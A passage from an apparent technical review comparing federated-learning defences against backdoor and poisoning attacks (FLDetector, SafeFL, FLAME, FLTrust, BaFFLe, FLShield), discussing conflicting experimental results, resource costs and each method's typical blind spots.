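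The results on uneven data are also confusing. Dou and colleagues write that FLDetector performs poorly when clients' data differ greatly. In their main test, however, it did worst against the scaled and distributed backdoors at the setting 0.1, which by their definition gives every client the same mix of ten classes but which they later describe as extremely uneven. A separate test, in which each client had only three classes, supports their claim better. FLDetector's accuracy under the distributed backdoor fell from 0.89 to 0.72, while SafeFL's was 0.99.

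### What the two comparisons have in common

In both studies, the researchers who designed the new method also chose the attacks and set up the rival defences, which can affect the results even when nobody intends it. For example, Zhang, Cao and colleagues used FLDetector to remove clients permanently after the first detection, while Dou and colleagues used it to reassess every client in every round. This difference may partly explain FLDetector's score of 0.65 without an attack.

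The studies are more trustworthy about the older defences, since neither group designed FLAME. The two groups found that FLAME was better than FLTrust against distributed backdoors. It gave lower backdoor accuracy on both datasets that Kabir and colleagues tested and on all five that Dou and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10, for example, Dou and colleagues measured 6% for FLAME and 35% for FLTrust. Against label flipping, FLTrust did better than FLAME on all four datasets that Kabir and colleagues tested.

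Broader tests by other researchers would be more convincing, but the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues included no detector that counts wrong labels.

### What each method requires

The next table compares the methods' practical requirements. The entries for uneven data summarise the experiments where there are any, and otherwise what follows from how the method works:

| Method | Server sees single updates | Labelled data | Extra computation | Extra communication | Uneven client data | Typical blind spot |
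|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Yes | None | Distance between every pair of updates | None | Ignores unusual clients | Malicious updates close together |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | None | Sorting the values of every parameter | None | Drops extreme honest values | Small shifts in many parameters |
| FLAME | Yes | None | Clustering | None | May discard scattered honest updates | Label flipping |
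| FLTrust | Yes | Small clean set at the server | One extra training run | None | Depends on the server's data | Malicious updates in the trusted direction |
| FLDetector | Yes | None | One prediction per client | None | Results conflict | Consistent training on false data |
| EnCAgg | Yes | None, but needs trusted clients | Two clusterings and a generator | None | Designed for it | Changes outside the two main directions |
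| SafeFL | Yes | None, makes its own | Making the data, then one test per client | None | Good in its designers' tests | Attackers who get through the first rounds |
| BaFFLe | No | At the clients | 22 models per validator | Model history for each validator | Voting helps | Slow poisoning, or no side effects |
| FLShield | Yes | At the clients | Many tests by validators | Blended models for validators | Good in its designers' tests | Damage that no validator's data reveal |

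Of these methods, only BaFFLe works with ordinary secure aggregation. A server that cannot see individual updates could also use FedGT, but FedGT reveals the sums of updates from small groups. Such a server cannot use the other methods, however well they perform.

Methods that rely on clients to run tests need far more communication than update-based methods, which send nothing extra because the server already has everything they use. Suppose a model takes up 10 MB and 25 clients take part in a round. If 20 validators each test all 25 blended models in FLShield's one-to-one version, the server has to send 500 models, or 5 GB. With five clusters, it sends 100 models, or 1 GB. BaFFLe's ten validators need about 2 GB.

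Detectors that inspect updates need computation and storage at the server. For 100 clients, Krum calculates 4,950 distances, each across all the model's parameters. FLDetector stores two model-sized lists for each of the last ten rounds, as well as every client's last update. With a 10 MB model and 100 clients, this takes about 1.2 GB. Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL needed up to 22.4 GB of extra storage but only moderately more time than plain averaging, and that FedREDefense was the slowest method they tested. A data centre can easily provide these resources, whereas validators on phones may not have the bandwidth for repeated downloads.

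### Detectors that use both kinds of evidence

Some detectors combine the two approaches. FLShield groups similar updates before validators test them, SafeFL relies on clustering in its first rounds, and FedGT uses both a group's errors and its parameters.

Researchers classify the same method differently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list FLShield under both defences that compare the directions of updates and defences that use clean data at the server. The first label is partly right because FLShield uses cosine similarity to make its blends, but the second is wrong because its test data belong to the clients.

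Combining the two kinds of evidence can help, since FLShield failed when validators tested local models without blending them first. As a rough comparison, FLAME, which groups updates without testing them, had a recall of 48.9% on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, while FLShield's cluster version had 81.1%. The two methods group updates differently, however, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

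Another way to combine them is to remove suspicious clients and then apply a robust rule to the rest. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues used the median alone on CIFAR-10, the A Little Is Enough backdoor worked on 95.2% of inputs. When they first removed the clients that FLDetector flagged, the backdoor worked on only 1.8%, even though FLDetector had missed two attackers. Both steps inspect updates, so this result supports using a second check but doesn't show whether adding an error test would help.

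Dou and colleagues combined an error test with update-based rules. They used SafeFL to remove clients, then aggregated the remaining updates with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum instead of plain averaging. Under the adaptive attack, the clustering version of SafeFL had a detection accuracy of 0.95 with plain averaging, 0.91 with the median, 0.90 with the trimmed mean and 0.94 with Krum. The update-based rules did not improve detection, probably because SafeFL had already removed most of the attackers. They might still protect the final model from the attackers that remained, but detection accuracy does not measure this.

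Fang and colleagues measured the final model when they added loss-based rejection to the trimmed mean. The addition fully offset one attack but made the model slightly worse under another.
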